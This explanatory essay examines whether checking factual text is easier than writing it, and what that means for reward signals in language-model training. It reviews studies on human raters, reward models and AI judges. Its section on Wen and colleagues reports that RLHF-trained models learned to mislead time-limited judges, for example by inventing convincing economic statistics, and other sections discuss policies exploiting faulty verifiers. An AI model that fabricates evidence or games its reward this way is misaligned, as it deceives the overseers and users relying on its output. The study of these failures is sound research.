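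John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disputes the general claim in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He traces the intuition to computer science, particularly to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve, so checking would be easier than solving for those problems. But NP excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check, so all that follows, Wentworth writes, is that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". His counterexample is the halting problem, since writing a program that stops is trivial but verifying that an arbitrary program stops is impossible in general.

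One commenter on the post traced the intuition to everyday life, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and recognizing useful software is easier than building it. On this view, hard cases needn't matter, because the person checking can refuse them. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is barely over, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, someone who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back.

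Another commenter argued that a writer should deliver a proof along with a claim, and that Wentworth's example leaves out the proof. In computer science, verifying means checking a proof, and outside mathematics a "proof" can loosely mean reasoning and citations. A writer who claims that a program stops should say why, and the checker can reject any explanation that is too hard to follow. In an example from the comments, someone multiplies two large primes, which is easy, but anyone who sees only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The difficulty disappears if the writer also supplies the two primes. Checking became easy in the same way in the table above when the copyist named the source.

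A third, more mathematical reply is that if a problem has a procedure for solving it, checking need never be harder than solving, because the checker can run the procedure and ignore the proposed solution. One would check the sum of two 900-digit numbers this way. The method also works for a single claim in the biography, since a checker can find out where the chemist studied and compare. It doesn't work for the whole biography, because a checker who wrote a second one would choose other facts, and the differences between the two texts would be little help in finding errors in either.

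The two sides disagreed more sharply about adversaries. Sending back doubtful cases works if the checker can recognize them, but someone searching for programs or claims that fool the checker will find ones that look fine, and nobody will send those back. The defenders of easy verification answered that a second party can point out the trick, which is then usually simple to confirm. One of them had looked at entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behavior and found that a layperson could recognize the tricks fairly easily once they were explained. But this shows only that known errors are easy to confirm. Another participant objected that a checker who fixes one problem after another still doesn't know whether any remain.

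The other main disagreement is about selection. People tend to delegate work they can check, so checkable tasks are overrepresented in everyday experience. They also expect less of a check than they may realize. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to find every mistake. One comment describes how websites avoid a difficult check. Many don't let users enter raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. Instead, they offer a simpler format in which harmful code is hard to write.

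Much of the disagreement is about how complete the check has to be. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano believes verifying solutions is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than the slogan. In a comment on that post, Wentworth argues that a single hard-to-verify property is enough to prevent people from delegating the work safely if their survival depends on it. He doesn't claim that most properties are hard to verify. Christiano's position is easier to defend if a check only has to catch a substantial share of the problems.

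A reward for factual text falls between the two. No one's life depends on the chemist's biography, and a checker that catches three of its four errors gives the policy useful information. But training selects for whatever the checker misses, much as an adversary would. Christiano's 2022 post is compatible with this. Among his points of agreement with Yudkowsky, he writes that there is probably no reward function we would be happy to see an arbitrarily smart AI optimize as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about rewards that get smarter along with the system in training.

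A developer could also follow the advice to send back doubtful cases by giving no reward for any claim that the checker can't quickly confirm. But the generated text would then lose true but obscure facts, which may be what a reader most wants from a biography of a little-known chemist.

### What models can judge and what they can produce

These arguments are about tasks, but a developer who wants to use a language model as the checker also needs to know whether models judge facts better than they produce them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures it as the improvement in accuracy from keeping only the model answers that a verifier rates highly. In the biography example, the verifier accepts 15 of the 16 true claims and one of the four false ones, so about 94% of the claims it accepts are true, compared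 with 80% of all the claims. This 14-point improvement is a related measure called verifier gain. A verifier that accepted claims at random would have a gain of zero.

Song and colleagues had models answer 3,610 factual questions without access to documents and then judge their own answers. The largest model, Qwen-2 72B, got 41% of its answers right, and filtering by its own judgement changed this by less than a third of a percentage point. The smaller models gained less than one point. The researchers suggest that a model can answer such a question only if it saw the fact in training, and that checking the answer afterwards adds little. They contrast this with four-by-four sudokus, where the 72B model went from about 9% correct to 26% by filtering its own solutions. None of the smaller Qwen-2 models improved on the sudokus, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard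 for a particular model to check.

A larger study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine benchmarks. Verification produced larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on knowledge. The researchers write that verifying an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

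Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) reached a different result in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text only stated the facts, and the researchers tested the models separately on producing and on judging them. Every model could judge a statement before it could produce the answer. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and leveled off higher.

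They found a similar pattern in commercial models. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If these rates held for the chemist's biography, the model would accept about 13 of the 16 true claims and reject three or all four of the false ones, without looking anything up.

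Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the gap closes once a model has seen a fact often enough. This may be part of the explanation. But Qwen-2 72B got more than half of its answers wrong, so for this to be the whole explanation, nearly all the questions would have to concern facts that it had learned either very well or hardly at all. A difference in method probably matters more. The researchers supplied the wrong answers in *The Future of Facts*, whereas the model in *Mind the Gap* judged wrong answers it had written itself. A model that associates the chemist with the wrong university will write the wrong university and then accept it as correct. Lu and colleagues found direct evidence of this. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the answers resembled their own, and verification gains were largest when they judged models from a different family.

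During training the checker is given the policy's own claims, so a policy that grades itself from memory is in the situation Song and colleagues tested. A different model should be a better checker. *LLM's Verification Problem* calls it circular to have one model solve and another verify if verifying is almost as hard as solving. That is too pessimistic if the two models make different mistakes, although models trained on much the same web pages will make many of the same ones.

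Judging from memory is also unreliable when a fact has changed. When Davidson and colleagues replaced one of their invented facts with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 show traces of the same weakness. Both were worse at rejecting a song that had held a given chart position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A judge with this weakness might accept both Jacob Zuma and Cyril Ramaphosa as the president of South Africa. The false claims in a biography are often near misses of this kind, such as a real award with the wrong year.

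All these experiments tested models without documents. A checker with a search engine can find information that the writer lacked, and then it doesn't need to be better at judging than at writing. The search that gives it this advantage also takes most of the effort.

### From asymmetry to a poor training signal

The case that expensive checking leads to bad rewards has four steps:

1. Plausible false claims cost much less to write than to check.
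2. Training needs a score for every rollout, so developers use a cheaper check than they would like.
3. The cheaper check accepts false claims that a full check would reject.
4. Training makes those false claims more common.

Checking costs more than writing, but the ratio between the two costs matters less than the total price of checking. If writing were free, the ratio would be infinite, but a developer could still afford a check that cost a tenth of a cent. Developers have to compromise when the price of a check at an acceptable error rate, multiplied by the number of rollouts, exceeds their budget.

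When a full check is expensive, developers could use it on fewer claims instead of switching to a worse check. A score based on five of the chemist's 20 claims, picked at random, is noisier than a score based on all 20, but the two match on average, and random selection keeps the policy from learning to be accurate only on the claims that get checked. A biased reward is therefore partly the developer's choice. This objection is weaker if developers can't afford even one full check, as may happen with claims that take a specialist hours to verify.

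Accepting some false claims isn't necessarily harmful either. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) includes a simulation in which a verifier picks the best of N candidates. If the verifier's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the expected gain in quality is

ρ × (the gain from a perfect verifier)

With ρ = 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the imperfect verifier achieved 50.2% of the perfect one's gain, and more selection never made the results worse. However, the errors in this simulation are random, while a low-effort check of factual text is likely to make systematic errors, which a policy can learn to exploit. The paper argues that human raters, reward models and AI judges all fail under enough optimization, because a model trained against them learns to get rewards for false claims.

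That conclusion is probably too strong for claims about facts the policy has already learned. If it has learned the chemist's birth year, the true year is as easy to write as a false one and at least as likely to pass the check, so training shouldn't favor the false one. But if her early employers appear only in a personnel file, the policy has no true answer to give and can gain reward only by leaving the subject out or by naming an employer that the checker will accept.

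## Human judges who cannot check every claim

In training from human feedback, the checker is usually a person with little time. At the professional annotators' pace of about three minutes per claim, a judge who has three minutes for the chemist's biography can check one of its 20 claims and has to judge the other 19 by how the text reads. An approval rate therefore means little unless readers know how much time the judges had.

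### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish correctness, human approval and training reward. Correctness is what the developer wants, and establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit. Human approval is one person's judgment after a few minutes. The training reward is typically a reward model's prediction of that approval. For the chemist's biography, correctness is 16 true claims in 20, approval might be a quick "looks good", and the training reward is the reward model's score.

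Approval is noisy even when the same person judges twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better.

Predicting approval adds further error. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o and two other language models predicted which of two long answers people preferred, and each was right less than 70% of the time. These were general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025. A newer model or one trained for this task may do better, but no model can reliably predict choices that the same people wouldn't make again.

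A prediction of human verdicts can also match them better than true correctness does. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced the human judge of a computer program with a check that ran two easy tests. This check had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two human judges and 0.49 between human verdicts and true correctness.

### What judges go by when time runs out

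In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group rate their overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

The team then told the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively and carefully checked a sample of the responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error.

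| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles by errors in exactly the wrong order. The cautious responses had the fewest errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they had the most. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay implies that they spent less than three minutes on each pair of responses, and they were also looking for six other kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues' own figures are rough, since they come from about 60 responses per style, and the researchers acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

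These instructions changed the content of the responses as well as the tone. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) isolated tone by changing only a few words, such as "might" to "definitely". Each of 800 people read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario, and said whether the explanation contained an error. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording reduced the odds that they reported an error by about 39%. Their stated trust in the system didn't change, so a developer who only asked judges how much they trusted a model would miss the effect. Moral judgements differ greatly from biographies, but this result makes it more likely that tone contributed to the effect in the earlier study.

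Readers in the same experiment were much worse at noticing skipped steps than invented details. They reported an error in 66% of the explanations with an invented detail, 39% of those that skipped a step, and 16% of those with no error. A judge of the chemist's biography would probably have similar trouble noticing that it leaves out her main discovery.

Length and fluency also affect the verdict. The annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* preferred longer responses until the text began to repeat itself. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible, and cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that the length of an explanation affects readers' confidence regardless of its quality. Judges may also let a general impression decide how they rate the details. Crowdworkers marked a response as less factual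 when Hosking and colleagues showed it next to a prompt it didn't belong to, although the facts in it were the same.

Quick judgements still contain some information about facts. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this by planting one to three wrong names, dates or numbers in one of two long answers while trying to keep the style unchanged. Annotators called 18% of the comparisons a tie, and in the rest they preferred the answer without the planted errors about 77% of the time. Errors therefore make a text somewhat less likely to be preferred when nothing else differs. During training, though, the policy can change its style as well as its facts, and it can sound more confident without doing any research.

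### A test with a three-minute limit

Wen and colleagues tested whether training for approval makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They used questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to consult the passage and decide which answer was right, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read it.

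The team trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, separately with two reward models. One reward model was trained on human verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbot responses. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which were which.

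A parallel experiment used programming problems and another 7B model. The reward was based on two easy tests. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

| Result | Questions, specialized reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
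| Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training with the specialized reward model, the judges did worse than chance. The last row, the false-positive rate, includes only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the rise. A few gullible judges can't explain it either, since the error rate rose for at least 71% of judges in each case. The judges of the questions used their full three minutes both before and after training.

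The model also invented evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set.

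As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate rose much less than in the main experiments. On the reading questions, judges often said they were unsure, because training had rewarded the model for picking the right answer, not for explaining it well. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

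### The missing passage

The reading experiment has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the ICLR machine learning conference, and found that neither reward model received the passage during training. A reward model given only a question, two answers and an argument can only score how convincing the argument sounds.

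The policy was hardly better informed, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. In most cases, the policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could gain reward only by making its answer sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

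They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the missing text and on either the older model or its prompts.

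The rerun also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether judges would have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators work under the same limits.

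That reply is somewhat persuasive for claims like those about the chemist's early employers, where the evidence is out of reach, much as it was in the original experiment. The claim about her birth year may be closer to those in the rerun. Together, the two experiments suggest that training for approval improves accuracy when the truth is within reach and mainly improves persuasion when it isn't. They are weak evidence about how often each case occurs in commercial training.

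The 7B models are also far less capable than current ones. It is hard to say which way this biases the result, because a stronger policy makes fewer errors, but its errors may be harder to spot.

The time limit is more realistic than it may seem. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court who review debt cases in which the defendant never responded. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, and a case file averages 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that it should have rejected 4% of them for serious defects and should have required the creditor to correct errors in 32% before approval.

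### Help for judges

An AI assistant could let judges check more in the same few minutes. Worledge and colleagues built the court an assistant that recommends a verdict on each requirement and highlights the passages it relied on. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those without it. The largest gains came on requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents.

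Factual claims are harder to check because the evidence could be anywhere on the web. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of help on 1,918 sentences from chatbot responses. They treated the majority verdict of three specially trained raters as the truth about whether each sentence was accurate. Less specialized raters, recruited online, judged about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

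The AI did worse when it was unsure. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only these sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

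Separate groups of raters then judged the difficult sentences with nine kinds of help from the AI. The table shows five of the ten conditions.

| What the raters saw | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% |
| The AI's search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 69.8% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

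Raters' accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount only when they saw the quotations without a verdict. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time if the AI was right, up from 71.3% without help. But their overall average implies that they were right only about 45% of the time if the AI was wrong, down from 61.5% without help.

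In the court trial, by contrast, the assistant's recommendations did help, perhaps because the cases were different. Jain and colleagues gave their raters sentences on which the AI was wrong 40% of the time, so following it was a bad strategy. A citation to a court file also resolves more of the question than a quotation from a web page does, because the legal requirements mostly concern what the file contains. For the chemist's biography, an assistant that finds a page from her university's archive is probably safer than one that says whether the claim about her degree is true.

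In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si and colleagues found that people rely too much on explanations that are convincing but wrong. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a model that critiques other models' output, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that seeing a model's input made people more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence.

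The two opposing arguments in the table are a simple form of debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides. The hope is that each side will expose the other's errors. Raters in this condition weren't misled when the AI was wrong, but they weren't helped when it was right either, and may have ignored the arguments. But this was a weak test of debate, because there was only one round, nobody had trained the model to argue for a given side, and raters had twice as much to read as with any other kind of help. In the studies that Jain and colleagues review, debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, for example because only they have read a passage, and otherwise brings little benefit. Debate might therefore help a judge if one debater has found the chemist's personnel file, but not if both debaters are guessing.

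With quotations and a majority vote, human raters reached 84.5% accuracy on the difficult sentences. Combining their verdicts with the AI's on the rest gave 91.3% on the whole set, almost 30% fewer errors than the AI made alone. People looked at only 15% of the sentences. This result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences it used to measure the result, and some of the raters had practised in earlier rounds.

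Practice raised unaided raters' accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. In that round, the quotations no longer gave a measurable benefit, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old. People may outperform a stronger checker on fewer sentences, and a developer would have to measure again which ones they are.

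### Many quick ratings or a few thorough ones

A developer with a fixed budget for human work can buy many quick ratings or a few thorough ones. If every rater shares a bias b and adds a random error with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average of n ratings is

b² + σ²/n

More ratings reduce random error but not bias. Bias harms training when it favors some responses over others, as the preference for a confident tone does. A bias that is the same for every response does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

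Suppose a judge has to choose between Biography B, with 16 true claims in 20 and a cautious tone, and Biography C, with 14 true claims and a confident one. The true difference in precision is 0.10 in favor of B. A quick comparison takes six minutes and has a random error of 0.30. A thorough one checks all 40 claims in two hours, has a random error of 0.10, and still gives C a bonus of 0.02 for its tone. The chance that the average of n comparisons favors B is

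Φ( (0.10 − tone bonus) × √n / random error )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice depends on the bias.

| Working time | Quick comparisons, no tone bonus | Quick comparisons, tone bonus of 0.15 | Thorough comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 63% | 43% | none finished |
| 2 hours | 93% | 23% | 79% |
| 20 hours | over 99% | 1% | 99% |

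If the judges' errors are purely random, 20 quick comparisons are better than one thorough one. But if the judges give more weight to a confident tone than to the two extra true claims, each additional quick comparison makes the wrong choice more likely. After 200, the developer would be almost certain, wrongly, that C is better.

Real raters' errors are partly correlated. In the Google DeepMind study, each sentence had an average of 5.5 quick ratings, and taking the majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Five equally accurate raters with independent errors would have reached about 90%. The raters must often have made the same mistakes, either because they shared a bias or because some sentences were hard for everyone.

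The later round gives a rough idea of what slower work can achieve. Raters averaged 13 sentences an hour, or 4.6 minutes per sentence, and single ratings made without AI help were right 82.7% of the time. The 5.5 quick ratings together took about 13 minutes and were slightly less accurate. Extra time is only part of the explanation, because the raters had also had more practice by then and the speed is an average over several experiments, some with AI help.

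The table doesn't show that thorough ratings leave time for fewer comparisons. A developer who spends two hours on one pair of biographies can't spend them on 19 other pairs, and a reward model needs examples of many kinds of text. It also averages out much of the random error in individual ratings, since it learns from thousands of comparisons. This makes quick ratings more attractive for training a reward model than for judging a single text. But if most judges prefer the confident biography, the reward model will learn that preference and apply it to every rollout.

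## Reward models that score text without looking anything up

A reward model learns from choices between two texts, but it has to score texts one at a time. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, describe the standard way to fit this number to people's choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

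exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. For each comparison, fitting tries to reduce the loss

ln( 1 + exp( r(rejected) − r(chosen) ) )

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

Suppose the reward model gives Biography B, with 16 true claims and a cautious tone, a score of 1.2, and Biography C, with 14 true claims and a confident tone, a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 69% that a person prefers B. If the annotator preferred B, the loss is 0.37 and the update widens the gap a little. If the annotator preferred C, the loss is 1.17 and the update narrows the gap, more than twice as strongly. The number of true claims affects this calculation only through the annotators' choices.

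To score a rollout, the reward model then processes the prompt and response in a single pass and outputs a number, without writing any text, running a search or splitting the response into claims. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) lists a price of $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At that price, processing a 500-token biography costs 0.015 cents, and processing all 32,000 texts in the training run described earlier costs about $5. The *VEX-Bench* agent would cost $5,700. A reward model is also much faster than the claim-by-claim checker VeriScore, which can take several minutes per response, according to Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The developer also pays for the human comparisons, but only once rather than for every rollout.

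### Two biographies and one birth year

If two copies of the chemist's biography differ only in her birth year, with the correct year, 1931, in one and 1934 in the other, a reward model could favor the true copy for two reasons. It may have learned the year from its original training text, as it probably learned Marie Curie's. Or the false year may conflict with something else on the page, as a birth year of 1943 would if the biography said she took her degree in 1952.

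If neither applies, the score can't depend on which year is true. If the chemist had really been born in 1934, the two texts and their scores would be the same, but the other copy would be the correct one. Kumar and colleagues argue more generally that no judge, however skilled, can recover a distinction that is missing from the input.

The two copies will still get slightly different scores, because any change to the text changes the calculation. Scoring them again won't average this difference away, since the same text always gets the same score. If the reward model happens to score 1934 higher, it does so in every rollout, and GRPO can magnify the difference when the other scores in the group are nearly equal. Collecting more comparisons helps only if the annotators look the year up and the reward model memorizes it.

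*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, using answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens written by Gemini 2.5. For every 1,000 tokens, the researchers inserted a false statement in one copy and a similar true statement at the same point in the other. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B was better at preferring the true copy when the false statement came late in the text. The researchers suggest this is because the responses in its training pairs differed mostly in their later parts. This reward model was weaker at the start of a text, where a birth year usually appears. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, did worse on longer texts and on errors in the middle. But GPT-4o had also written the inserted statements, so its results are weak evidence about facts it has never seen.

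*RewardBench 2* includes a broader factuality test with 475 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model or judge has to pick the one accurate answer out of four without searching.

| Model | Type | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | Language model as judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 82.7% |
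| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model as judge | 67.4% |
| Random guessing | | 25.0% |

These are good scores, and newer models have probably learned more facts. But Malik and colleagues used two language models to judge which answers were accurate, and kept only the answers on which the two agreed. Errors that language models can't recognize are therefore either missing from the test or labeled as accurate. A reward model could score 100% and still fail the birth-year test for an obscure chemist.

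### Language models as judges

Unlike these reward models, a language model prompted as a judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which helps it catch errors that can be detected from the text alone. When Huang, He and colleagues tested whether models could pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most reward models were right about 70% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%. A judge that reasons could also notice that two dates in the biography contradict each other, but it could not determine by reasoning alone whether the chemist was born in 1931 or 1934.

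Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured how much a judge gains from seeing the evidence. They used 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a particular document. Three judges assessed each claim with and without that document. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the least expensive, but it scored lower without the document than either of the other two did with it.

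This probably understates what judges can do from memory, because the labels record whether a particular document supports a claim, which a judge can't know without seeing the document. In another test, on short factual questions, the judge without evidence rejected 20% of correct answers when it was given only the answer, but 54% when it was also given the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question made the judge recall its own answer and reject anything different, although the two prompts also differed in wording. When a small model revised its answers to such questions using advice from a judge without evidence, the answers got worse.

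In these experiments the judges already had the right document. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) had judges search the web instead. Four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters assessed short answers to factual questions, and the researchers accepted a verdict only if the judge was confident enough to keep errors among accepted verdicts at or below 20%. On one set of questions, Qwen3-8B gave acceptable verdicts on 7% of answers from memory, and on 82% when it could search if unsure. When a stronger model had written the answers, search raised the share only from 22% to 47%. With a 5% error limit, no judge gave acceptable verdicts on more than 21% of the answers in any set, even with search.

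Searching can also do harm. It made the judges in this study less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. *CaseFacts* (2026) reports that a language model's verdicts on claims about US Supreme Court decisions were right 60.0% of the time without web search and 57.4% with it. The searches sometimes returned cases that had little to do with the claim. Kumar and colleagues tested this problem directly by giving a judge the source for a different question. The judge then made 20.9 unfounded complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 without a source and 7.5 with the right one.

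### Two error rates and one number

Gupta and Joshi combine a verifier's false-positive rate (the share of false claims it accepts) and false-negative rate (the share of true claims it rejects) into a single number, J. If errors depend only on whether a claim is true, a text in which a share p of the claims is true gets, on average, a credited share of

(1 − false-negative rate) × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

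This equals the false-positive rate plus J × p, where

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, J is 0.7.

| True claims | Credited, on average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 0% | 20% |

The verifier slightly underrates the text with 80% true claims and overrates the text with 50%, so a real difference of 30 points shrinks to 21. GRPO compares rollouts only with each other, so this matters less than it may seem. Biographies A to D, with 18 down to 12 true claims, would get average rewards of 0.83, 0.76, 0.69 and 0.62, which are in the right order and still evenly spaced.

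But a single check is noisy. With 20 claims, the credited share typically differs from its average by about seven points, as much as the gap between neighboring biographies. Biography C would score at least as high as Biography B about a third of the time. The policy still moves in the right direction on average, but training requires more groups.

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), J determines both the direction and the strength of this learning signal. At zero, the verdicts contain no information about the truth, and below zero, training favors false claims. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested had a J of 0.13 to 0.17 without the document and 0.55 to 0.59 with it. If their errors were random, a real ten-point difference in precision would appear in the judges' scores as less than two points without the document and nearly six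 with it.

A reward model does not classify claims as true or false, so J in this sense cannot be calculated for it. The birth-year test provides a similar measure, the change in score when a true claim is made false.

### Random errors and errors the policy can learn to cause

As long as J is positive, random errors mostly slow learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in a training set. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training has a fixed length or a KL penalty. False positives do somewhat more damage than false negatives at the same J. In a programming experiment with a J of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors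 were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Systematic errors are different because the policy can learn to cause or avoid them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on arithmetic problems with deliberately faulty verifiers.

| Fault in the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Delay: slower learning, similar final accuracy |
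| Rejects correct answers in a certain format | Delay: the policy stops using the format |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Plateau: accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response that contains a certain word | Plateau or collapse, depending on the word |

The verifier that accepted near misses is the most relevant to biographies. Its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. From then on, nearly every rollout earned the full reward, so the groups contained no differences in reward to learn from. A fact-checker that accepts a birth year three years off could stall training in the same way.

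These experiments also produced the collapse to 0.6% accuracy mentioned in the background section. The models adopted the whole style of answering that went with the rewarded word, rather than just adding the word to their usual answers. One word went with mostly correct working, and accuracy reached a plateau. The other went with made-up calculations, so rewarding it destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

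The verifier's error rate at the start of training doesn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues saw a complete collapse even though the initial false-positive rate was very low. Another verifier, which accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, caused a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides, and so made more mistakes, caused only a plateau. Gupta and Joshi report from the same experiments that a better predictor is the extra reward a feature brings multiplied by how often the policy initially produces it. The policy didn't exploit a word that earned the false reward only half the time, because the extra reward was too small.

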